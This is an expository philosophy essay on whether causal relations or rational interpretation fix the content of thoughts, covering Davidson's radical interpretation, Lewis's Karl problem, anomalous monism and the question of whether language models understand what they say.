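# Whether rational patterns or causal facts give thoughts their content, and whether machines understand what they say

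## Mental content and the two proposals for grounding it

Intentional content is what a mental state is about and how it represents things as being. A belief that it is raining is about the weather and represents it as rainy. Philosophers have disagreed since the nineteenth century about where such content comes from, and two proposals have dominated the debate for about fifty years. Causal theorists trace the content of a thought to its causes, the information it carries, or its history. Interpretivists trace it to whichever interpretation makes the best rational sense of the whole creature. Conversational computer programs are a new and awkward case for both camps, because people disagree over whether these programs understand even the true and relevant sentences they produce.

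### What a belief has

Ana believes that there is milk in the fridge. The words after "that" give the content of her belief. The belief is true if there is milk in the fridge and false if there is none; these are its truth conditions. Ana could also hope or doubt that there is milk in the fridge. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude towards something that can be true or false.

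Now suppose that Ana formed her belief by glancing at a carton of oat drink. The carton caused the belief, but the belief is false of the carton. This is called misrepresentation, where a state's content is false of what caused the state. Ana's small son believes that the tooth fairy drank the milk. His belief has a content even though there is no tooth fairy. The belief that a ghost drank the milk has a different content, even though there are no ghosts either.

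The "how" in the definition matters as well as the "what". The logician Gottlob Frege pointed out in 1892 that someone can believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is, though both are names for the planet Venus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intentionality* notes that this is a difficulty for a simple causal theory, since both causal chains lead back to the same planet.

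Franz Brentano, the philosopher who brought the medieval word "intentionality" back into use in 1874, thought that all mental phenomena have this directedness and that nothing physical has it. He was puzzled that thinking of something looks like a relation but does not behave like one, as he explained in a 1911 passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intentionality*. If one thing is larger than another, or causes it, both exist, but if someone thinks of a thing, only the thinker has to exist. Brentano suggested that thinking might be merely "quasi-relational". The puzzle was harder for his successors, who wanted to fit the mind into the natural world, because physical relations cannot connect a thinker to something that does not exist, such as the tooth fairy.

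In *Conceptual Inversion and the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Schweizer presents Brentano's position as an argument with two premises. The first is that intentional content characterises the mind, and the second is that intentional content cannot be explained naturalistically. Brentano concludes that the mind cannot be explained through natural events and processes. Most recent philosophers reject this conclusion by denying the second premise, which is why they need a theory of content. Schweizer accepts the second premise and rejects the first.

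Words and pictures have content too, but they apparently get it from people. A shopping list is about milk because Ana wrote it to remind herself of milk. Derived intentionality is content that a thing has only because someone uses it or designed it to mean something. If Ana's thoughts also had derived content, someone's use or design would have to give them that content, and the same question would arise about that person's thoughts. So philosophers usually suppose that some states have original intentionality, which doesn't depend on anyone's use or design. Both proposals are accounts of original intentionality. Some of the disagreement about machines is between people who agree that a chatbot's sentences are meaningful but disagree about whether their meaning is derived.

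### Three questions

The dispute between causal theorists and interpretivists is easier to follow when split into three questions, because a philosopher's answer to one does not settle the others.

1. Do the physical facts fix all content?
2. Which relation picks out the right content, a causal link or best rational fit?
3. Can anyone state that relation without normative words such as "ought" or mental words such as "believes"?

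Answering yes to the question about physical facts means accepting that content supervenes on them: two creatures cannot differ in what they think without some physical difference between them or their surroundings. Supervenience is only a claim about what varies with what, while grounding is the stronger claim that the physical facts also make it the case that a creature has the thoughts it has. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, asked for grounding. He imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and nothing yet about his mind, and explained that he was not asking how anyone could find out what Karl believes: "Rather: how do the facts determine these facts?"

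The physical facts in question have to include facts about the world outside the person's head. In a 1975 thought experiment, Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet where the clear liquid people call "water" is a compound other than H2O. People there would describe it just as people here describe water, but their thoughts would be about the other compound. A year earlier, Lewis had let his interpreter use Karl's physical history and the causal dependences among the physical facts.

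To explain which relation selects a thought's content, causal theorists begin with the sense in which smoke means fire. Crane (1998) notes in *Intentionality as the mark of the mental* that misrepresentation has given them great difficulty. If a state is about whatever causes it, then Ana's state when she glanced at the oat drink was about milk or oat drink, and so it was true after all. Causal theorists need a reason to say that milk fixes the content while oat drink merely causes errors.

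An interpretivist starts instead with what Ana does. She carries her coffee to the fridge and opens the door. She might believe there is milk inside and want milk in her coffee, or believe there is white paint inside and want paint in her coffee. Either pair of attitudes would lead her to do the same thing. This is underdetermination, in which the permitted evidence fits several incompatible assignments of content. Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, calls it a "huge problem" for interpretivists who rely only on the fit of means to ends.

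One remedy is to use a stronger notion of rationality. Pautz reports a distinction between two kinds of rationality in *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, a review of the most developed recent version of interpretivism. Structural rationality is coherence among attitudes, such as having consistent beliefs and fitting means to ends. Substantive rationality is responding well to reasons, such as believing what the evidence supports. The paint-drinking Ana is structurally rational but substantively very irrational, since she has watched milk go into that fridge for years and has no reason to want paint in her coffee. If the correct interpretation is the one that makes her most rational in both ways, the paint interpretation is ruled out.

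Chalmers doubts that substantive rationality plays this role. He argues that we can easily imagine agents with no morals, and with only a little more trouble agents who refuse to learn from experience, but that it is very hard to imagine one who rejects the simplest deductions. This suggests that some departures from reason threaten the idea of a mind more than others do. It does not explain what else rules out the paint, and Chalmers's answer is that perception supplies more of the content.

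In practice, each camp also uses the relation the other favours. Davidson, in *Mental Events*, holds that if someone perceives that a ship is approaching, an approaching ship must have caused their belief that one is. Williams, as Pautz explains, goes further. He uses a causal theory to fix the content of perception and of basic bodily decisions, and uses rational fit only for beliefs and desires. The camps disagree about which relation determines the correct assignment of content when several remain possible.

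Jerry Fodor pressed harder than any other causal theorist for limits on the vocabulary a theory of content may use. According to *Has content been naturalized?*, he placed two conditions on such a theory. It must use no semantic or intentional terms, and it must allow a thinker to have one contentful state without having any others. He set the first condition because he thought content could not be one of nature's basic ingredients. Segal, in *Keep Making Sense*, quotes his slogan: "If aboutness is real, it must really be something else."

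Interpretivists disagree about whether mental facts can be reduced to physical or natural ones. Lewis's principle of charity, the rule that an interpretation must make its subject largely rational and largely right, is stated in normative terms, since it has the subject, Karl, believing what he "ought to believe". Lewis nevertheless thought that a broad enough language of physics could state the mental facts, though he added that this does not follow from the claim that physical facts determine them. Williams's account uses no representational terms but, in Pautz's judgement, does not reduce the facts about rationality to natural ones. Davidson thought that no reduction was possible, because we revise our ascriptions of attitudes in the light of an ideal of rationality that has no place in physics.

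The table lists the positions of seven philosophers. Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan are causal theorists who appeal to biological or learned function, and Daniel Dennett is an interpretivist who ties belief to successful prediction.

| | Do the physical facts fix content? | What picks out the right content? | Without normative or mental words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fodor | Yes | A causal link between a mental symbol and a property | Yes |
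| Dretske | Yes | What the state has the function of indicating | Yes |
| Millikan | Yes, with evolutionary history included | The function of the state for the mechanisms that use it | Yes |
| Lewis | Yes, as far as anything does | Best rational fit with evidence and behaviour | Yes, he thinks |
| Williams | Yes, given the standards of rationality | Best rational fit, on top of causal contents for perception and action | No representational words; the normative ones remain |
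| Davidson | Yes, as far as content is determinate | Best rational fit, with causes in the world as part of the evidence | No |
| Dennett | Yes, as far as content is determinate | The most predictive interpretation of a rational agent | No |

The first column hardly varies. None of the interpretivists in the table thinks that two creatures could believe different things if they were physically identical, in physically identical surroundings and with the same past. On their view, the physical facts settle what a creature believes, and standards of rationality determine which beliefs those facts amount to. Similarly, the arrangement of the pieces settles whether a chess position is checkmate, and the rules determine which arrangements count. The common description of interpretivists as holding that rationality rather than physical facts gives thoughts their content is therefore misleading.

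Byrne's *Interpretivism* gives a short argument that an interpretivist should accept supervenience. If the facts about someone's attitudes are just what an ideal interpreter would judge them to be, then two subjects differ in their attitudes only if the interpreter would judge them differently. The interpreter would surely not do so unless the subjects or their environments differed physically. So there is no difference in attitudes without a physical difference. The argument also allows for indeterminacy, because if it is indeterminate whether one of two physical twins believes something, the interpreter will judge it indeterminate for the other as well. The argument assumes that the interpreter applies the same standards to both, but an interpreter who did otherwise would not be ideal.

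The drawback, listed in the table's last column, is that an ideal interpreter has beliefs of her own, so an account that mentions her explains belief in terms that already assume it. Byrne concludes that interpretivism, as he defines it, is not a theory of what constitutes content. He also denies that Lewis is an interpretivist, since Lewis's all-knowing interpreter is only a way of dramatising the problem. Most writers use "interpretivist" more broadly, as the word is used in the table, for anyone who thinks that to have an attitude is to be correctly interpretable as having it, where correctness depends on rational fit.

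### Understanding what one says

A tourist in Budapest reads a Hungarian sentence aloud from a phrasebook without knowing what it means. It means "I am allergic to nuts," and the waiter understands it. The words have that content in Hungarian but not for her, so if the waiter brings a walnut cake, she will not conclude from her own sentence that the cake is unsafe for her.

Her case suggests a working account on which someone understands what she says if her words have content for her and she uses that content in inference and action. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees. In the Internet Encyclopedia's example, a person who understands what horses and sheep are should be able to describe their differences and predict fairly well how they will behave.

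For an interpretivist, the two halves of the account are hard to separate, because a speaker's inferences and actions are a large part of what makes one interpretation of her correct. Fodor thinks one half can exist without the other, since he allows a thinker with a single contentful state and nothing to infer from it. Some philosophers will think the two halves together are not enough. John Searle, as Schweizer describes him, bases original intentionality on consciousness, and would want to know whether the speaker is aware of what her words mean. The working account leaves out this requirement because including it would settle whether machines understand before anyone had examined one.

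### How a language model is trained

The machines at issue are mostly language models, which are neural networks that engineers train to predict text. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes how they work and how they are trained. A network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Text enters as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds them up, transforms the sum and passes the result on. These results are the network's activations, and they change with every text, while the weights stay fixed once training is over. In pretraining, the network receives stretches of text from a corpus of often trillions of words and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm repeatedly compares these predictions with the actual next tokens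 and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The resulting network continues text plausibly but converses poorly. In posttraining, engineers adjust the weights further, using example answers to sample prompts and people's rankings of alternative responses, until the network behaves like an assistant.

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a language model cannot believe or understand anything because it only predicts the next token. This inference ignores posttraining and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Their point does not show that a language model has beliefs, but it does mean that one has to examine what the trained network does and what happens inside it, rather than infer the answer from the training objective.

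## A speaker of an unknown language and Davidson's argument from rationality

The American philosopher W. V. Quine asked how much of a language an outsider could recover from behaviour alone. In *Word and Object* (1960) he imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. To test it, she asks "Gavagai?" on other occasions and notes whether the speaker assents. Suppose he assents whenever he can see a rabbit and never otherwise.

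She now knows when he accepts the one-word sentence "Gavagai", but not what the word refers to. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts, and anyone who points at a rabbit also points at one of its parts. To point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that, she must already have translated the local word for "same", and a translator who prefers rabbit parts can translate that word as "belongs to the same animal as". The two adjustments cancel out, so every answer the speaker gives fits both translations.

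Quine concluded that linguists could write rival translation manuals that fit everything the speakers are disposed to say but disagree about what many sentences mean. He called this the indeterminacy of translation. He held not only that the evidence leaves the choice between manuals open, but also that no further fact makes one of them correct.

Quine was also pessimistic about psychology. He agreed with Brentano that nobody could reduce talk of beliefs and desires to non-intentional terms. As Davidson recounts in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), Quine thought one could conclude either that psychology needs an independent science or that such talk is baseless, and in 1960 he chose the second. Davidson agreed that this reduction was impossible, but tried to show that talk of belief has a good basis in the practice of making sense of people.

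### From sentences held true to meanings

Davidson began by asking about understanding rather than translation, because someone can know that "Es regnet" translates "Il pleut" without knowing what either sentence means. As Gross puts it in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, he asked what knowledge would enable someone to understand a speaker, and what evidence could support that knowledge without assuming what it is meant to explain. Radical interpretation is his name for working out someone's beliefs, desires and meanings with no prior knowledge of any of them.

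The knowledge Davidson had in mind is a theory of truth for the speaker's language. The logician Alfred Tarski had shown how a short list of rules can yield truth conditions for infinitely many sentences. Ludwig (2011), in *Donald Davidson*, illustrates this with French. Under one rule, "Jean" refers to John, and under another, "Marie" refers to Mary. A third rule makes a sentence of the form "*a* aime *b*" true if and only if the person named by *a* loves the person named by *b*, and a fourth makes "Ce n'est pas le cas que" reverse the truth value of the sentence that follows it. Together, these rules imply that "Ce n'est pas le cas que Jean aime Marie" is true if and only if John does not love Mary. Tarski had defined truth by taking translation for granted, whereas Davidson took truth for granted and used it to explain meaning.

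His example of a speaker, in a 1973 paper called "Radical Interpretation", is Kurt, who says "Es regnet". The interpreter knows no German. She cannot start from what Kurt means or believes, since that is what she wants to find out, but she may be able to tell that he holds the sentence true. Holding true is a mental attitude, so her evidence is not purely physical. But it is the same attitude towards every sentence, and she can recognise it without knowing what any sentence means. Over several weeks she finds that Kurt holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near him and rarely at other times. So she tries out this rule:

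"Es regnet", spoken by Kurt at a given time, is true if and only if it is raining near Kurt at that time.

Her observations also fit a different story, in which "Es regnet" means that it is dry and Kurt is wrong about the weather every time he looks out of the window. Whether he holds a sentence true depends on what it means and on what he believes, and she knows neither. If she knew what he believes, she could work out what his sentences mean, and vice versa.

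Davidson breaks this circle with the principle of charity. The interpreter works out Kurt's meanings by assuming that he is mostly right about what is in plain view and that his beliefs are mostly coherent. She can then identify his mistakes. If Kurt says "Es regnet" when a neighbour's hose is spraying his window, she can keep her rule and conclude that his belief is false. Charity doesn't require agreement about everything. According to Davidson, agreement about general regularities usually matters more than agreement about single cases, and agreement about what anyone can see matters more than agreement about what is hidden or inferred. He admitted that such rules are hard to make precise.

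The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* sets out his two answers to the objection that a theory of truth is too weak to give meanings. The objection is that, because snow is white and grass is green, it is correct to say that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. Davidson's first answer is that the interpreter must derive each such statement from rules for single words, and these rules also apply to other sentences. If "Schnee" meant grass, Kurt would be talking about grass when he points at a snowdrift and says "Das ist Schnee". His second is that the statements must hold as laws, so they must also be correct in situations that never arise. If snow were grey, "Schnee ist weiss" would be false, even if grass were still green.

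Neither answer rules out Quine's alternative translation, on which the speaker's word refers to rabbit parts instead of rabbits, because rabbit parts accompany rabbits in every possible situation. Davidson accepted this much indeterminacy and thought it harmless. He compared it to giving a weight in grams or ounces, and held that meaning is what all adequate interpretations have in common. But an ounce and 28.35 grams are the same weight, while a rabbit and its ear are different things. Davidson can treat the two translations as equivalent only because he thinks there is nothing more to what a word refers to than its contribution to the truth conditions of whole sentences.

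Fodor and the linguist Noam Chomsky objected that neither children nor working linguists learn a language in this way. Davidson agreed, but replied that he had never offered a method for learning one. He wanted to know what would make interpretation possible in principle, because we may learn what it is to have beliefs from the assumptions every interpreter must make. A causal theorist can reject this step from interpretation to the nature of belief. If a causal link between a symbol in Kurt's head and the rain fixes the content of his belief, an observer may be unable to work out that content from the sentences Kurt accepts.

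### Solving for belief, desire and meaning together

Holding true is a crude measure of belief, since people believe things to different degrees. To interpret a word like "Tiefdruckgebiet" (an area of low pressure), which names nothing one can point at, an interpreter has to know what Kurt counts as evidence for what, and so how far his confidence in one sentence rises with his confidence in another. She also needs to know what he wants, because she cannot predict what he will do from his beliefs alone. From 1980 Davidson therefore started instead from the attitude of preferring one sentence true rather than another. For example, Kurt might prefer "Es schneit" true rather than "Es regnet". His preference depends on what the sentences mean to him, how much he values what they describe, and how likely he thinks various outcomes are, so the interpreter now has three unknowns to work out.

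Frank Ramsey had solved a problem with two unknowns in the 1920s. A person's choices depend on how much he values the outcomes and how likely he thinks they are, but an observer sees only the choices. Ramsey started with an event that the person considers as likely as not. Suppose Kurt prefers beer to tea, but doesn't mind whether a coin toss gets him beer on heads and tea on tails or the reverse. If he doesn't care about the coin itself, he must think heads and tails equally likely. An observer can then use bets on the coin to measure how much Kurt values other outcomes, and then measure his other degrees of belief.

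The interpreter can't use this trick at the start, because Kurt has to understand a bet before he can choose it, and she has to know what he understands by it. Davidson turned instead to Richard Jeffrey, whose decision theory needs no bets. In Jeffrey's system the desirability of a sentence is the average desirability of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. If *s* is any sentence, then "*s* or not-*s*" can be true in just two ways:

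des(*s* or not-*s*) = prob(*s*) × des(*s*) + prob(not-*s*) × des(not-*s*)

It makes no difference to anyone that it will either rain or not rain, so Jeffrey gives such trivial truths a desirability of 0. The two probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the probability of *s* gives:

prob(*s*) = des(not-*s*) ÷ (des(not-*s*) − des(*s*))

If "Es regnet" has a desirability of −3 for Kurt and its negation has a desirability of 1, then his degree of belief that it is raining is 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or one quarter. The formula rests on the idea that bad news is worse for someone who expected good news. If Kurt would be equally glad to learn that his train is on time and that his team has won, but would mind a late train more than a defeat, then he is more confident that the train is on time than that his team has won.

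To use the formula, the interpreter has to know which of Kurt's expressions means "not", and Davidson showed how she could find out. The formula implies that a rational person cannot prefer both a sentence and its negation to a trivial truth, or prefer a trivial truth to both of them. The interpreter can look for an expression that joins two sentences and whose place in Kurt's preferences always respects this constraint. Davidson argued that, among the connectives whose results depend only on the truth values of the sentences they join, only "not both" would fit, provided that Kurt has some preferences at all. Logicians can define the other such connectives from "not both". For instance, "not both *s* and *s*" is equivalent to "not *s*".

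Now the interpreter can work out Kurt's degrees of belief and the strengths of his desires, although she still does not know what any of his simple sentences mean. To find out, she watches how his degrees of belief change. If his confidence in "Es regnet" rises when rain starts in front of him, she has her rule for that sentence. For "Tiefdruckgebiet", she looks at which other sentences raise or lower his confidence in sentences containing the word.

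Davidson offered this procedure as an informal proof that the evidence could be enough. No one could carry it out on a real person, and he did not suggest that anyone should. The proof assumes that Kurt's preferences form the pattern that logic and decision theory require. By Davidson's account, the theory would be strictly true only of a perfect logician. But without some such pattern, the interpreter could not calculate a degree of belief.

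### Why no strict law links mind and brain

This role for rationality is the basis of Davidson's case against reducing the mental to the physical. In "Mental Events" (1970) he approached it through the failed attempt to define beliefs in terms of behaviour. Someone might propose that a man believes there is life on Mars if he says "Yes" when asked "Is there life on Mars?" This definition works only if he understands English, heard the question and meant to answer it. Each condition added to fix the definition is itself mental, and Davidson thought more would always be needed.

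Davidson called this holism a clue, but it cannot be the whole argument, because physical measurement is holistic too. We can assign lengths to objects only if "longer than" obeys certain rules throughout, such as that if *a* is longer than *b* and *b* is longer than *c*, then *a* is longer than *c*. For Davidson, the difference is that in interpretation the standards of rationality also apply to the person being interpreted. A physicist only has to reason well about her steel rods, while an interpreter has to reason well about Kurt and also find that Kurt himself reasons tolerably well, by standards that can only be her own.

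Suppose a strict law, one with no exceptions and no "other things being equal" clause, connected a certain brain state with the belief that it is raining. A neurologist finds that state in Kurt's brain, so according to the law he believes it is raining. But Kurt is hanging out his washing, has left his umbrella at home and says the weather is lovely, and everything else about him makes most sense if he believes it is dry. If we go by the brain state, we are no longer using the word "belief" for what makes sense of people, and in Davidson's phrase we have changed the subject. If we go by the interpretation that makes most sense of Kurt, the law has an exception, so it was not strict.

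A defender of such laws can reply that the case might never arise, because the brain state might occur only in people whose other attitudes fit it. Davidson could not rule this out. He allowed that true generalisations might link mental and physical descriptions, and denied only that we could have reason to trust them as exact laws. He also conceded that he could not prove his view.

Other philosophers have tried to supply the missing step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* discusses Jaegwon Kim's 1985 reconstruction. If Kurt believes that it is raining, and that if it is raining the streets are wet, then rationality requires him to believe that the streets are wet, and no interpreter would credit him with the first two beliefs while denying him the third. Kim takes this connection to be necessary. If strict laws tied each of the beliefs to a brain state, one could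 derive the connection from a physical law about how one brain state leads to another. But physical laws could have been different, so the connection would not be necessary. On Kim's reading, Davidson therefore rejects the laws that tie beliefs to brain states. As the encyclopedia's discussion brings out, however, Kim's argument needs exceptionless laws about which beliefs go with which, and Davidson denied that there are any.

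John McDowell appeals instead to the breadth of rationality. It includes weighing evidence and deciding what to do all things considered, as well as deduction, and McDowell thinks that nobody can turn this into a set of rules. If he is right, no physical formula could match exactly the cases in which an attribution is reasonable. This fits Davidson's own remark that there is no definite, short list of the basic principles of rationality. But the conclusion then depends on a claim about rationality that a defender of psychophysical laws need not accept. Jackman argues in *Belief, Rationality, and Psychophysical Laws* that Davidson's argument is plausible only as long as we blur different understandings of the ideal of rationality, and that no consistent understanding of it supports the argument.

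Davidson had another argument against reducing mental states to brain states, which does not depend on rationality. Sunburn is by definition damage caused by the sun, so two patches of skin could be exactly alike although only one was sunburnt. Davidson held that thoughts are similar, because what a thought is about depends partly on how the thinker acquired it. He later illustrated this with Swampman, an accidental duplicate of himself with no past. Causal theorists can agree with this argument, because it rules out reducing thoughts to what is inside the skull but not reducing them to something that includes the thinker's history and surroundings. Only the argument from rationality counts against this wider reduction, which Fodor and Dretske hope for.

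### How reasons can be causes

Davidson was sure that beliefs and desires can cause physical events, even if no strict law links minds with the physical world. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a man wants to swat a fly, relieve a cramp and greet a friend. Any of these wishes would make it reasonable for him to move his hand, but he may have moved it only because he wanted to greet the friend. Davidson asked what "because" could mean here, if not that this wish caused the movement and the others did not.

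He thus held three principles that seem to conflict:

- Some mental events cause physical events, and some physical events cause mental events.
- Whenever one event causes another, some strict law covers the two of them.
- No strict law predicts or explains events described in mental terms.

Davidson reconciled them by distinguishing events from their descriptions. If an explosion destroyed a bridge, and the explosion was the day's most newsworthy event, then the day's most newsworthy event destroyed the bridge. Newsworthiness appears in no law of nature, but a law may cover the two events under different descriptions. In the same way, when Kurt's decision to wave causes his arm to rise, some strict law must cover the two events. The law cannot describe the decision as a decision, so the decision must have another description under which the law applies to it. Davidson thought only physics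 could provide one, since only physics promises a closed system of strict laws. An event with a physical description is a physical event, so Kurt's decision is a physical event.

Davidson called this position anomalous monism. It is "monism" because every mental event is also a physical event, and "anomalous" because no strict laws govern mental events under their mental descriptions. Earlier philosophers who identified the mind with the brain had expected scientists to match each kind of mental state with a kind of brain state. Davidson's position doesn't require such matches. Kurt's decision to wave and Ana's are both brain events, but they may be physically quite different.

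The principle about strict laws is the easiest to doubt. Nobody can produce an example of a strict law, and many sciences manage without one. A law that gives only probabilities can still be strict if nothing further would improve its predictions, so quantum physics is less of a threat to the principle than it might seem. Davidson later argued that the idea of causation requires strict laws, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this argument as not entirely convincing. Without the principle, the argument that mental events are physical events fails, although the argument that mental kinds are irreducible still holds.

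### Kim's objection

Kim thought that Davidson had kept mental events as causes only by making their mental properties causally irrelevant. On Davidson's view, events fall under strict laws because of their physical properties. If one event causes another because of the properties that bring them under a law, then Kurt's decision raises his arm because of its physical properties, and the fact that it was a decision to wave makes no difference. Dretske illustrates this kind of irrelevance with a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but the glass would have shattered whatever they meant.

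Davidson replied in "Thinking Causes" (1993) that causation is a relation between events, and that it holds however we describe them. In his view, properties matter to explanations and laws but not to whether one event caused another, so it makes no sense to ask whether an event had its effect "as mental" or "as physical". He added that mental properties do make a difference, because they supervene on physical ones. If Kurt had not decided to wave, he would have differed physically in some way, and his arm might have stayed where it was.

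This appeal to supervenience is weak. A car's shadow cannot move across a wall unless something physical changes, such as the car's position, but the shadow does not move the car. Davidson's reply to Ted Honderich, who had raised much the same objection before Kim, is more promising. Davidson pointed out that geology, biology and economics also have no strict laws, only rough generalisations that hold when other things are equal. If the lack of strict laws made a property causally irrelevant, erosion would play no causal role in shaping valleys. Rough generalisations also hold for minds. People who want to stay dry and believe that it is raining tend to take umbrellas, whereas not even a rough generalisation links the meaning of a song with broken glass.

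The comparison with geology groups beliefs with other accepted causes, but Kim had a further argument that applies to geology too. He asked what an event's other properties could contribute if its physical properties are already enough to bring about its effect. Anyone who takes this to show that beliefs have no effects should be ready to conclude the same about erosion. Kim preferred to avoid this conclusion by reducing the higher-level properties to physical ones, but Davidson had argued that mental properties can't be reduced in this way.

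### People who reason badly

Davidson's approach assumes that people are largely rational, but psychologists have collected a good deal of evidence that they are not. In a 1983 study, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an outspoken young woman called Linda who had been concerned about discrimination as a student. In one version, about 85 per cent of participants thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Stephen Stich argued in the 1980s that people could plainly be as irrational as such findings suggest, and that no philosophical theory of belief should rule this out in advance.

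In the same decade, Christopher Cherniak objected that a believer must make some of the inferences that logic allows, but cannot be required to make them all, because any creature's capacities are finite. A truth table that checks whether a set of beliefs is consistent doubles in length with each additional independent belief. Even a machine that checked each line in the time light takes to cross a proton would need longer than the age of the universe to check 138 beliefs.

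Davidson accepted that people can reason badly, and he described a case of his own. He once walked into his neighbour's house by mistake. When his neighbour's wife offered him a drink, he thought it exceptionally kind of her to do so in his home, and when he noticed unfamiliar furniture, he supposed that his wife had been rearranging things. Only after some time did he see that the room was a mirror image of his own. He argued that the irrationality lay in the conflict between his far-fetched explanations and his own standards for choosing among hypotheses, not in any single belief. On this view, irrationality in general is a conflict among one person's attitudes, and a person needs many sensible attitudes before any of them can conflict.

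The same reply applies to the experiment about Linda. To report that the participants made a mistake in reasoning, Tversky and Kahneman had to assume that the participants understood "bank teller", "and" and "more probable", and were trying to answer the question. If the participants had given equally strange answers to every question about Linda, we would naturally have concluded that they took the words to mean something else. Davidson observed that the more irrational we take someone to be, the less clear it becomes what any of his attitudes are. He allowed that a person may believe that he is bald and also believe that he is not, by keeping the two beliefs apart, but held that nothing the person did could show that he believed an open contradiction, such as that he is both bald and not bald.

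This answers the claim that the experiments refute charity. Cherniak's point is more serious, because it applies to the technical version of the theory, in which the interpreter calculates Kurt's degrees of belief by assuming that his preferences are perfectly coherent. If they are only roughly coherent, several sets of numbers will fit them about equally well, and she will need some further way to choose among them. Davidson noted that people in tests of decision theory seldom satisfy it perfectly but also seldom depart from it absurdly. That makes the theory a useful approximation, but it leaves open how rational a creature must be to have beliefs at all.

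Stich had a different explanation of why we cannot make sense of wildly irrational people. In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990) he argued that we say what someone believes by comparing his state of mind with our own, and that the comparison breaks down if he thinks very differently from us. On this account, interpreters try to read others as similar to themselves, mistakes included. An interpreter who is prone to the error about Linda should therefore expect Kurt to make it too, whereas under the principle of charity she would look for a more sensible reading of his answer. Similarity is a descriptive matter, so if Stich is right, the account doesn't need standards of rationality, and Davidson loses the premise his argument against reduction depends on. Davidson thought that similarity could not replace rationality, because an interpreter must know what Kurt's thoughts are before she can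 ask whether they resemble hers, and to find that out she has to see what they give him reason to think and do.

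## Karl and Lewis's problem of reading a mind from physical facts

Davidson's interpreter begins with a fact about Kurt's mind, namely which sentences he holds true. A year after Davidson published his paper about Kurt, Lewis replied with a version of the problem in which the interpreter does not have even that. She knows only the physical facts about Karl, from the light that reaches his eyes to the particles in his body, and has to work out three things:

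- what Karl believes and desires, and how strongly, as we would put it in our language
- what he believes and desires, as he would put it in his own language
- what the sentences of his language mean

An interpreter might discover that Karl believes snow is white and still not know that he would say "ownsnay isyay itewhay", Lewis's Pig Latin stand-in for a foreign sentence.

The interpreter needs principles that connect physical facts to mental ones. Lewis thought everyone already knows these principles, because they are the platitudes we use to understand one another, such as that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want. He later called this common knowledge folk psychology. In his view it defines the words "belief" and "desire", so nothing counts as Karl's beliefs and desires unless it more or less fits the platitudes. It is an empirical claim that human beings have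 states that fit them, though one so well confirmed that we take it for granted. Lewis kept scientific discoveries out of the definition because including them would change what the words mean.

### Six constraints

Lewis organised the platitudes into six principles. Under the principle of charity, the interpreter credits Karl with the beliefs and desires he ought to have. Lewis preferred a version that allows for the life Karl has led over a cruder one that simply gives him our beliefs and desires. On Lewis's version, some common method of learning from evidence should lead roughly to our beliefs given our evidence, and roughly to Karl's beliefs given his. If everyone Karl has met told him that whales are fish, the interpreter should credit him with that mistake, because we would have made it in his place. Similarly, some common set of basic values should lead to our desires given our beliefs,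 and to Karl's desires given his. The match need only be approximate, because upbringing can change people's values and habits of reasoning. Karl may, for example, have learned to like raw eel. This version of charity partly resembles Stich's appeal to similarity.

The rationalization principle connects attitudes with behaviour. If Karl's arm goes up, the interpreter should look for beliefs and desires that make raising it a good thing to do. Lewis used "behaviour" to mean bare bodily movement, such as Karl's fingers pushing a pen along a certain path. Signing a cheque is not behaviour in this sense, since it involves an intention. Lewis stated the principle in terms of decision theory. What Karl does at a given time should have the highest expected utility of all the things he could do then. Expected utility is a probability-weighted average, like Jeffrey's desirability.

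The other four principles concern language. The principle of truthfulness connects what Karl's words mean with what he and his neighbours expect of one another. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, then Karl should want not to shout it unless there is a lion, should believe there is a lion when he hears it, and should believe that his neighbours do likewise. The principle of generativity requires a finite and reasonably simple set of rules for the meanings of all Karl's sentences, like the rules for French in Davidson's kind of theory. According to the manifestation principle, what Karl is disposed to say should normally express what he believes, unless he has reason to lie or keep a secret. The triangle principle keeps the three parts of the solution consistent. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, and Karl is 90 per cent sure that one is, then he must be 90 per cent sure that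 "Ionlay!" is true.

Lewis described Davidson's method as solving for beliefs and meanings together, starting from the sentences Karl accepts and using only charity, generativity and the triangle principle. He thought this gave language too much weight, since a man who climbs a tree when he sees a lion has shown what he believes without saying anything. Lewis's interpreter therefore works out all of Karl's attitudes first, using charity and rationalization and treating speech as one more kind of behaviour. She then uses truthfulness and generativity to find the meanings that fit those attitudes, and the triangle principle to express the attitudes in Karl's own words. She does not need the manifestation principle, because a rational speaker who follows the convention of truthfulness will normally say what he believes. Davidson's later procedure partly answers Lewis's criticism by starting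 from preferences, but these are still preferences among sentences.

### Karl's umbrella

Suppose that carrying an umbrella is a bother of 2 to Karl, on a scale that also measures how bad it is for him to get wet. Under the rationalization principle, he takes the umbrella whenever

credence in rain × badness of getting wet > 2

where a credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. This morning he takes it. He might have a credence of 0.3 in rain and mind getting wet to degree 10, or he might have a credence of 0.6 and mind to degree 5. The product is 3 in both cases, so his choice fits both interpretations equally well.

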